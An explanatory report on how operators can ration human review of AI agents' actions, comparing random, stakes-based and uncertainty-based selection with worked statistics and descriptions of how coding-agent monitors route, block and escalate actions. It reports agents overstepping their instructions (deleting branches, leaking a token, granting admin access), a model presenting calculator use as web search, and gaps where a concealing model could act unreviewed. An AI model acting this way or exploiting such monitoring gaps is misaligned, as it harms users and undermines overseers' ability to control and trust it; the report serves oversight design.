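# Choosing which autonomous AI decisions humans should review under a limited budget

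## What is human review of an agent's actions meant to achieve, and why is it rationed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it act as well as write. Companies already run agents that change and deploy code, settle simple insurance claims and answer customers. In human review, a person reads one of an agent's actions, with enough context to judge it, and decides whether it is acceptable. Agents take far more actions than people can read, so their operators have to choose which ones to review. They might choose the actions with the highest stakes, those where a model's confidence is lowest, or a random sample. The best choice depends on what the review is for.

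### One action, and two moments to review it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis. A tool call is one request from the model to a piece of software, for example to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), edit a file, send an email or make a payment. In this report, an action means one tool call. This unit is convenient because an operator can log and count tool calls whatever the agent is for, but Anthropic acknowledges that a call viewed in isolation does not show how actions add up to a longer course of behaviour.

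Most of an agent's actions are routine, but some are harmful, meaning here that a fully informed reviewer would refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster inside the company, and a third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. The article attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, in which the model took initiative that the user had not intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents may also make unauthorised payments and leak private data.

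A person can review an agent's action before or after it runs. If the review comes first, the agent waits while the person approves or refuses the action. A refusal prevents the harm, but the review delays the agent and interrupts the person. A reviewer who comes in afterward works from a log, so the value of finding a harmful action depends on what anyone can still do about it. Nobody can take back a sent email, but a file edit inside a project is easy to reverse because version control software keeps the earlier states. Claude Code's automatic mode lets such edits through without a check.

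*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who draw a similar line. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, lets an agent write code overnight and finds the finished pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) in the morning. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured his agent so that it cannot send emails or Slack messages on its own.

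*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an output's priority for review should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, its impact, how much effort it takes to read, and whether an intervention could change anything. Reviewing an irreversible action is therefore much more valuable before it runs than afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues would do most review before actions run, arguing that people need to assess an agent while it is working because checks of finished output miss many of its errors.

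Reviewing actions after they run scales better than reviewing them beforehand. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) in five months. A monitor is an automated system that scores or blocks an agent's actions, and this one checked them after they had run. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. OpenAI hopes that faster checks will eventually happen before the agent acts.

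### Detection, estimation and deterrence

The most familiar aim of human review is detection, which means finding particular harmful actions and stopping them or repairing the damage. Success is the amount of harm that reviewers find, so any clue about where harm lies is worth using to choose which actions to review, and those actions need not resemble the unreviewed ones.

One aim of review is to estimate how much harm occurs in total, including in actions nobody reviews. Operators need this estimate to decide whether to give agents wider permissions, whether a new model behaves worse than the old one, and whether they have enough reviewers. Anthropic pursued this aim in its February study, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude classified the calls, and about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The study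 estimated these shares for all the traffic but did not stop any harmful actions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) likewise treats human judgements as a budget for reducing the error of an estimate, which is a different problem from catching individual mistakes.

Both aims produce a percentage, so they are easy to confuse. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in which a monitor approved them. Among sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with user approval and 2.4% of those with monitor approval. Because they cover only flagged sessions, these figures don't show how often an ordinary session goes wrong, and comparing them assumes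 that the pipeline flags both kinds of session in the same way. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts across tens of millions of trajectories are also an unreliable measure of how rare misbehaviour is, because they count only what the monitor noticed and many came from staff who were deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

Deterrence prevents harm through the expectation of review. A taxpayer who expects an audit, for example, may declare income that no auditor would have looked for. This idea may not carry over to software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable for what it does, so an operator cannot treat it quite like an apprentice who earns trust. Review can still deter the people around the agent, such as a developer tempted to give it more access than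 it needs. It could also change the agent's own behavior, without anything like fear of punishment, if training has rewarded whatever passes review or if the agent pursues a goal that a refusal would block. An agent that takes the review rule into account when choosing how to act is called a strategic agent. If an agent is not strategic, review cannot deter it, but the other aims of review remain.

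These aims conflict when reviewers are scarce. If reviewers read only the actions that look worst, they will probably find a good deal of harm, but the share of harmful actions among those they review will be far higher than among all actions. Reviewing this way also lets a strategic agent learn which actions go unreviewed.

### Why people cannot read everything

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, each of which set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Nearly all the harmful actions in the incident log were execution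 decisions. In the study, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve, so the people best able to judge an agent's work also have more actions to review per prompt.

Agents also run for longer without anyone stepping in. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds in the February study and had hardly changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. By August, Vorwerck reported, Claude was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which asked for approval of each command. The Nuro engineer had an agent run from ten in the evening until five in the morning, and during the day he runs three or four sessions in parallel.

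Meanwhile, users stop approving each step. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either started a session that way or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear, compared with 93% in the company's earlier engineering article. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a monitor checks actions before they run and a person mostly sees only the exceptions.

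The 97% approval rate alone does not show whether people review actions carefully or approve them out of habit. If only a few actions in a thousand are harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve more than 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but paid testers in an Anthropic trial caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

Anthropic offers a more hopeful reading of the February data. Experienced users approve less but interrupt more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. The company concludes that oversight requires being in a position to intervene, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That seems right for a person at a keyboard, but it has little bearing on an agent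 left to work overnight. On Anthropic's public interface, human involvement also fell as tasks grew harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Human review of finished code is also under strain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled most of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise,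 which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company therefore had no good estimate of the effect of reducing human review.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI authorship had a formal review by a second person, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from roughly 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. The evidence for a general gap in review rates between AI-written and other code is weaker. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific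 people account for it.

Operators can still change the size of the budget. Reid and colleagues recommend that they set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, and slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or hire more reviewers when the load exceeds it. Even then, people will not read everything, since the agents were meant to reduce their work. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes how this changes the supervisor's job. One person may follow a single agent in detail, but a supervisor with hundreds of agents must decide which of them deserve scrutiny, and weigh the drawbacks of each interruption against the risk of an irreversible error.

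### Three ways to spend the budget

The review budget is the number of actions human reviewers can read, or the hours they can spend reading them, in a given period. A selection rule determines which actions they review. The most exact way to describe such a rule is by the inclusion probability it gives each action, which is the chance that reviewers will receive that action.

Under a stakes rule, the operator scores every action by how bad it would be if it were wrong, and reviewers start with the highest scores. This stakes score combines severity, reach (how many people or systems the action touches) and reversibility. The strict form is a cut-off rule, which sends every action above some score to a reviewer and none below it, so each action's inclusion probability is either one or zero. In the February study, Anthropic had Claude produce something close to a stakes score, from 1 (no consequences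 if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), but used it to describe traffic, not to select actions for human review. A stakes score does not measure how likely an action is to be wrong, so a routine payroll run scores high every month even though it is nearly always fine.

An uncertainty rule sends people the actions with the highest uncertainty scores, which measure how unsure a model is whether an action is acceptable. The model may be the agent itself or a separate monitor. Claude Code does an informal version of this when it stops to ask the user a question. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests two more formal scores, entropy and margin, with budgets of 5% to 50% of cases. Entropy is high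 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and margin measures how near a case is to the point where the decision would flip. Operators can also combine uncertainty with stakes. Reid and colleagues propose a triage that sends an action to a person if it is irreversible or high-impact, or if the system's confidence in it is low.

The remaining option is a uniform random sample, which ignores everything the operator knows about an action. Each action has the same chance of being reviewed, equal to the number of reviews the budget allows divided by the total number of actions. A harmless file search is as likely to reach a reviewer as any single bank transfer. This is often a wasteful way to detect harm, but the selection does not depend on anyone's prior opinion about where the harm lies.

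How many harmful actions a rule finds also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful, and the catch rate, which is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognises it as harmful. The probability of detecting a given harmful action is its inclusion probability multiplied by the catch rate, so an action with no chance of being reviewed will go undetected however good the reviewers are.

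### A fleet that takes 10,000 actions a day

An invented example lets us compare the rules on equal terms. A company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and its reviewers can read 200 of them. The actions fall into three classes by how much is at stake.

| Stakes | Actions | Harmful actions | Base rate | Harm from each harmful action | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 4 | 2% | 100 units | 400 units |
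| Medium | 1,800 | 18 | 1% | 10 units | 180 units |
| Low | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 1 unit | 20 units |
| All | 10,000 | 42 | 0.42% | | 600 units |

The numbers are round, but the scale is realistic. An ordinary coding session with four prompts and ten actions per prompt produces about 40 actions, so 50 engineers who each start five sessions a day would produce 10,000. If a reviewer needs two minutes per action, reviewing 200 takes six hours and forty minutes, or most of one person's working day. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 333 hours.

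High-stakes actions make up 2% of all actions and account for two thirds of the harm, but only 4 of the 42 harmful actions are high-stakes. Nearly half of the harmful actions are low-stakes, and together they account for about 3% of the harm. A review rule can therefore do well on the amount of harm it finds and poorly on the number of harmful actions it finds, or the reverse. The budget equals the size of the high-stakes class, so a cut-off just below that class selects all 200 of its actions and none of the other 9,800, whereas a uniform random sample gives every action a 2% chance of review.

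The example assumes that, before anyone reads an action, the operator can tell which class it belongs to but not whether it is harmful. Harm counts as found when a reviewer reads the harmful action, whether before or after it runs. At first, the agents do not react to the rule. Reviewers catch every harmful action they read (a catch rate of one) until the section on reviewers' mistakes drops that assumption. A real operator with a log and a stakes score can fill in the table's column of actions, but has to estimate the column of harmful actions from whatever the reviewers read.

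## What can a purely random sample of actions find and prove?

A uniform random sample is the easiest of the three rules to analyse because every action has the same chance of review. Suppose reviewers draw n actions from a log of N, and K of the N are harmful. Each harmful action escapes review with probability 1 − n/N. All K escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^K, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 1 − (1 − n/N)^K. The true chance is slightly higher because reviewers never draw the same action twice. For the invented fleet, with 200 reviews, 10,000 actions and 42 harmful ones, the formula gives 57.2% and the exact calculation gives 57.3%.

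The sample contains nK/N harmful actions on average, or 0.84 a day. Reviewers read 200 actions a day and find no harmful ones on 43% of days and exactly one on another 37%. Their chance of finding at least one of the day's four high-stakes harmful actions is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%. That chance takes 37 days to reach 95%, and by then the agents would have taken 148 such actions.

A bigger sample raises the chance of finding a harmful action, but slowly when there are few to find. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the day's 42 harmful actions, reviewers would have to read about 690 actions. For the same chance of finding at least one of the four high-stakes ones, they would have to read about 5,270, more than half the log.

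*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies the same kind of calculation to audits in which independent auditors question researchers to check that somebody understands work that AI largely wrote. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. At lower rates, according to the paper, auditors need some clue about where to look. The fleet's base rate of 0.42% is about a twelfth of the lowest rate in the paper, and at that base rate a 99% chance of finding a harmful action takes about 1,100 reviews.

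### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that all n = 200 reviews come back clean. If the base rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 0.05, since any higher base rate would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

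If all 200 reviewed actions are harmless, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1.5%, or 150 harmful actions a day. The true number is 42, so reviewers will often find no harmful actions in a day's sample even though the agents are doing harm. A clean sample also doesn't rule out three and a half times the true number.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting series of endoscopic operations without a single death or complication. The paper recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. Smaller samples need the exact formula, and their bounds are very loose. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly through office tasks, such as closing a support case or correcting a contract price, and counted the runs that did damage. No damage in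 eight runs was still compatible with a damage rate of up to 36.9%, and no damage in sixteen runs with a rate of up to 20.6%. One task went wrong in 4 of 32 runs, and at that rate about a third of eight-run samples would contain no failures.

Small samples matter here because a uniform sample includes few actions from any rare class. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, such as one sex or age group, but warns against treating the rule's bound as an estimate, since a side effect nobody has observed can then appear more common than it is. In the fleet, a sample of 200 contains four high-stakes actions on average. If all four are fine, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that less than 53% of high-stakes actions are harmful.

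Ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more reviews, and every one of them has to come back clean.

| Base rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean reviews needed | Days at 200 reviews a day | Hours at two minutes a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 | 1,000 |

These figures apply to the agents' long-run rate of harmful actions, and they can be too optimistic if errors cluster within a session. Finding the harmful actions in a single day's log is harder. If a log of 10,000 actions contains one harmful action, a rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 9,500 of the actions to have a 95% chance of including it.

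A report of zero harm tells readers little unless it includes the number of reviews. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which looked at how AI developers report their safety tests, notes that a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention one safety study that found no cases of a behaviour in 2,800 runs, and a system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that gives a rate of 0.0%. The 2,800 clean runs imply an upper bound of about 1 in 930 on the behaviour's rate, but nobody can calculate a bound from the 0.0% alone.

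### Acceptance sampling

Requiring a sample with no harmful actions can also fail a good fleet. Suppose the true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 10,000 and the operator wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The fleet is ten times safer than required, but it would still fail about 26% of the time because the 2,995 reviews would include at least one harmful action.

Manufacturers dealt with this problem a century ago. Acceptance sampling, which the Bell telephone system developed in 1924, is a procedure for deciding whether to accept a lot (a batch of similar pieces) after inspecting only some of it. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929), the inspector draws a random sample and counts the defective pieces. If the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number, the inspector accepts the lot, and otherwise inspects every remaining piece. The plan's designer chooses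 the maximum tolerable share of defective pieces, and the chance of accepting a lot with that share, known as the consumer's risk. In the paper's worked example, lots contain 1,000 pieces, the maximum is 5% defective, the consumer's risk is 10%, and the factory normally turns out 1% defective. The plan that requires the least inspection on average is to check 130 pieces and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. Inspectors then check an average of 164 pieces per lot, including the full inspection of lots that fail.

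Accepting lots with a few defects in the sample can require less inspection overall than a stricter plan. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for a factory that produces 0.45% defective pieces, close to the fleet's base rate. The lots again contain 1,000 pieces, and the limit is now 3%. An inspector who tolerates no defects in the sample needs to sample only 75 pieces per lot, but must inspect every piece in 29% of the lots, for an average of 340 pieces inspected per lot. An inspector who tolerates two defects needs a sample of 170, but the average falls to 205.

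An operator could treat each day's log as a lot, though the fit is imperfect. Dodge and Romig assume that the pieces in a lot were all made under much the same conditions, but a log may mix bank transfers with file searches. Their procedure also requires inspecting every piece in a lot whenever its sample fails. The fleet's review budget rules that out, so the operator would have to respond in some other way, perhaps by pausing the agents or withdrawing some of their permissions. In 1941 Dodge and Romig added that sampling may be unsuitable where a characteristic is vital to how the product works and inspecting every piece is feasible. The 200 high-stakes actions arguably meet that description.

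NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* says the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality. An operator who wants to know how much harm the agents are doing needs a different calculation.

### How good is the estimate?

With 2% coverage, each reviewed action represents 50 actions in the log, so the natural estimate of the day's harmful actions is 50 times the number of harmful actions in the sample. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true value. It can still be far off on any one day. The only possible estimates are 0, 50, 100 and so on, and the true number is 42.

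The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. To calculate it, let y be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other. Reviewers draw each action with probability n/N. An action adds y × N/n to the estimate if drawn and nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is y² × (N/n − 1). If we treat the draws as independent, the variance of the whole estimate is (N/n − 1) times the sum of y² over the log, and the standard error is the square root of that. Here N/n − 1 is 49 and the sum is 42, so the standard error is about 45, slightly more than the 42 harmful actions the operator is trying to estimate.

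For the total amount of harm, y is the harm in units, and the sum of squares is 4 × 100² + 18 × 10² + 20 × 1², or 41,820. The standard error is about 1,431 units on a true total of 600. The relative error is more than twice that of the count because squaring gives so much weight to the largest values. The four high-stakes harmful actions contribute 40,000 of the 41,820.

On about 92 days in 100, the sample contains none of those four actions, and the estimate averages about 200 units, a third of the true value. On nearly all the other days it contains one, which adds 5,000 units by itself. The estimate is right on average over many days, but a single day's estimate is usually much too low and occasionally far too high.

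Pooling days helps if the agents' behaviour stays the same, because the standard error of the daily average falls as one over the square root of the number of days. Reducing that error to a fifth of the true value takes about 29 days for the count and about 142 for the harm. A uniform sample of this size is therefore tolerable for tracking how often agents misbehave from month to month, but nearly useless for tracking how much damage they do.

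### Harm that nobody thought to score

Random sampling has a large advantage over the other two rules because it needs no score. Whoever designs a stakes score or trains a monitor has to decide in advance what harm looks like, so an action that is harmful in an unforeseen way may score low on both. A uniform sample can still include that action.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Before releasing a model, researchers take a representative sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. An automated audit then looks for bad behaviour, including kinds nobody has listed. In a retrospective test, the audit found what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. This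 was the only new kind of misalignment the company knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and the audit would have found it before release. However, this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The uniform sample also gave better estimates than a targeted one. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), compares it with prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the targeted prompts in 7.

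Williams and colleagues argue that coverage requires both a sample large enough to contain the behaviour and an auditor able to recognise it. Their own test for new misbehaviour used about 700,000 sampled items, for which the rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 230,000. But they assumed that the audit could miss a behaviour that appeared only once and would reliably catch only those that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once. Together, these assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out to about 1 in 35,000. A model read the items, which would take human reviewers nearly ten years at a total of 200 a day.

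Even at that scale, OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Why re-running a model does not solve the problem

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that N independent samples contain on average only N × p examples of a behaviour with probability p. Several groups found ways around this in 2026, but every method involves running the model again.

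Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single deterministic try, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random tries. To avoid making 10,000 tries per request, the researchers altered the model's internal activations so that harmful answers became common, and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. These estimates are unbiased, and 500 to 1,000 samples were enough to match the results from 10,000 tries.

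Reichherzer and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures, which wasn't enough to estimate the failure rate. Measuring the rate directly took a few hundred thousand runs. They instead reversed the effect of the fine-tuning until failures were frequent, then extrapolated back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate failure rates near 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured value.

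Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a 1 in 10,000 event might become four successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, the same as the fleet's daily budget, to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce excessively long output.

These methods require generating fresh outputs under conditions where failures are common, and knowing how those conditions relate to ordinary ones. The operator of a fleet has only a log of actions, each of which happened once, in a particular state of the repository or database. Whether deleting a branch was harmful, for example, may depend on whether a colleague still needed it. Reviewers can read more of the day's actions but can't generate more of them. They can still sample suspicious actions more often and weight the results to compensate, which requires only the log.

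Simulation can partly predict how an agent will behave before release. Williams and colleagues re-ran about 120,000 coding-agent trajectories from inside OpenAI, with another model imitating the tools, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict. A model asked to tell the real trajectories from the simulated ones did little better than chance. But small differences between a simulation and the real system can still cause large errors. In the chat study, the re-runs predicted that GPT-5.4 would do calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and production environments. People who read a random sample of real traffic would avoid this problem, but at 200 turns a day they would wait two weeks on average to see one case.

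## What does reviewing the highest-stakes actions catch, and what does it leave unseen?

Reviewers who read a uniform random sample of 200 actions usually miss all four of the fleet's high-stakes harmful actions, and find an average of 12 units of harm a day. If they read the 200 high-stakes actions instead, they see all four, which account for 400 of the day's 600 units. But they leave the other 9,800 actions unread, including 38 harmful ones that account for the remaining 200 units.

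### Building a stakes score

A stakes score has to be assigned before anyone knows whether the action is harmful. Anthropic re-graded flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Besides severity, reach and reversibility, an operator may want to score privilege, meaning what the agent's credentials allow it to do. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Granting such a role does no damage by itself, but it increases the damage that every later action under that role could do, so a score based only on immediate effects would be too low.

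*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tests an airline's customer service agent and combines several factors in a short list of rules to score its tasks. A task scores 5 if it should involve an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a record and needs a payment or a confirmation, 3 if it only changes a record, and 1 if it only looks something up. Irreversibility alone is enough for the top score, so permanently cancelling a cheap ticket would outrank taking a large payment that the airline can refund. Multiplying the factors would avoid this, but then misjudging one factor, such as rating a deletion as recoverable, could reduce a dangerous action's score almost to zero.

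### Cut-off rules and graded rules

A cut-off rule uses only the order of the scores. If the cut-off falls between a file edit and a bank transfer, it makes no difference whether the transfer scores twice or a hundred times as much. A graded rule also uses the sizes of the scores, giving high-scoring actions a higher inclusion probability but leaving the others some chance of review. Suppose the fleet's high-, medium- and low-stakes actions score 100, 10 and 1, matching the harm in each class, and the operator makes inclusion probabilities proportional to these scores. Each action's chance of review is then 43%, 4.3% or 0.43%, respectively.

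| Rule | High-stakes actions read | Medium | Low | Harmful actions found | Units of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 4 | 36 | 160 | 0.84 | 12 |
| Graded by stakes | 87 | 78 | 35 | 2.6 | 182 |
| Cut-off | 200 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 400 |

These figures are daily averages for a budget of 200 reviews. For an operator who knows only each action's class, no rule finds more harm than the cut-off, because reviewing a high-stakes action finds 2 units of harm on average, against 0.1 for a medium-stakes action and 0.0025 for a low-stakes one. Doubling the budget to 400 would find only 20 more units, and finding 580 of the 600 units would take 2,000 reviews.

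The advantage of reviewing high-stakes actions also depends on how often they go wrong. If 0.1% of them went wrong instead of 2%, reviewing one would find no more harm on average than reviewing a medium-stakes action. This could be the case for an operator whose high-stakes actions are mostly routine payroll runs.

Reviewers read every high-stakes action, so their count of four harmful ones has no sampling error. But it doesn't show how many harmful actions are in the rest of the log, because the count would be the same whether the other 9,800 actions included none or thousands. Applying the 2% rate to all 10,000 actions would give an estimate of 200 harmful ones, nearly five times the true number, while assuming that the reviewers had found everything would give 4. Pooling more days would improve an estimate from a random sample, but it doesn't help here because the same kinds of action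 go unread every day.

### How current products route actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's engineering article. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a monitor meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The monitor's default list has more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, searching for usable credentials and deploying to production.

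Anthropic's documentation page *Configure auto mode* distinguishes hard denials, which apply whatever the user asks, from soft denials, which a specific request can override. Sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside service is blocked by a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Force-pushing, which can overwrite a repository's shared history, is blocked by a soft denial. The user can authorise it by asking to force-push a particular branch, but not by asking to clean up the repository.

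When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running in a script with no user to ask, the process stops. Users can also write rules that require their approval for certain actions, such as pushing to a repository, whatever the monitor would have decided.

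Stakes therefore mostly determine which actions the monitor reviews. A person sees an action when the user has asked to, when the agent chooses to check with the user, or when the agent has been blocked repeatedly. If the monitor wrongly approves a single catastrophic action, a person may never see it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

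OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can typically read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, anything the sandbox allows runs without review. If the agent needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file outside that folder, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent. Codex interrupts the main agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

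*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the main agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At these ratios, the hypothetical fleet's human reviewers would receive three actions a day and leave 197 of their 200 daily reviews unused.

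In a synthetic test, the reviewer agent denied 90.3% of overeager actions, but the test covers only actions that come up for review. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

Amazon Web Services recommends a more general scheme in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. An automated filter first removes clear policy violations, so reviewers get the ambiguous cases. If nobody responds in time, the request moves to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The guidance does not include having people review a sample of actions from the autonomous tier, so an operator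 who follows it exactly would have no estimate from human review of the harm those actions cause.

### Spending a test budget by stakes

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury measured how much it helps to take stakes into account when the review budget is small. They used 824 recorded trials across 70 airline-service scenarios. In each trial, an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served a simulated customer. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions and their outcome did not match a reference answer. They weighted each failure by the scenario's impact score, from 1 to 5.

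The policy keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. At each step it draws a random value from every distribution, multiplies each value by that scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then uses the result to update that scenario's distribution. This method, called Thompson sampling, tends to run uncertain scenarios early on and drop those that keep passing. A statistical model also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

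| Trials | Found by uniform testing | Found by the policy | Possible with perfect foresight | Policy relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 215 | 250 | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 124 | 375 | 470 | 3.0 times |
| 300 | 372 | 906 | 1,006 | 2.4 times |
| 700 | 858 | 1,054 | 1,057 | 1.2 times |

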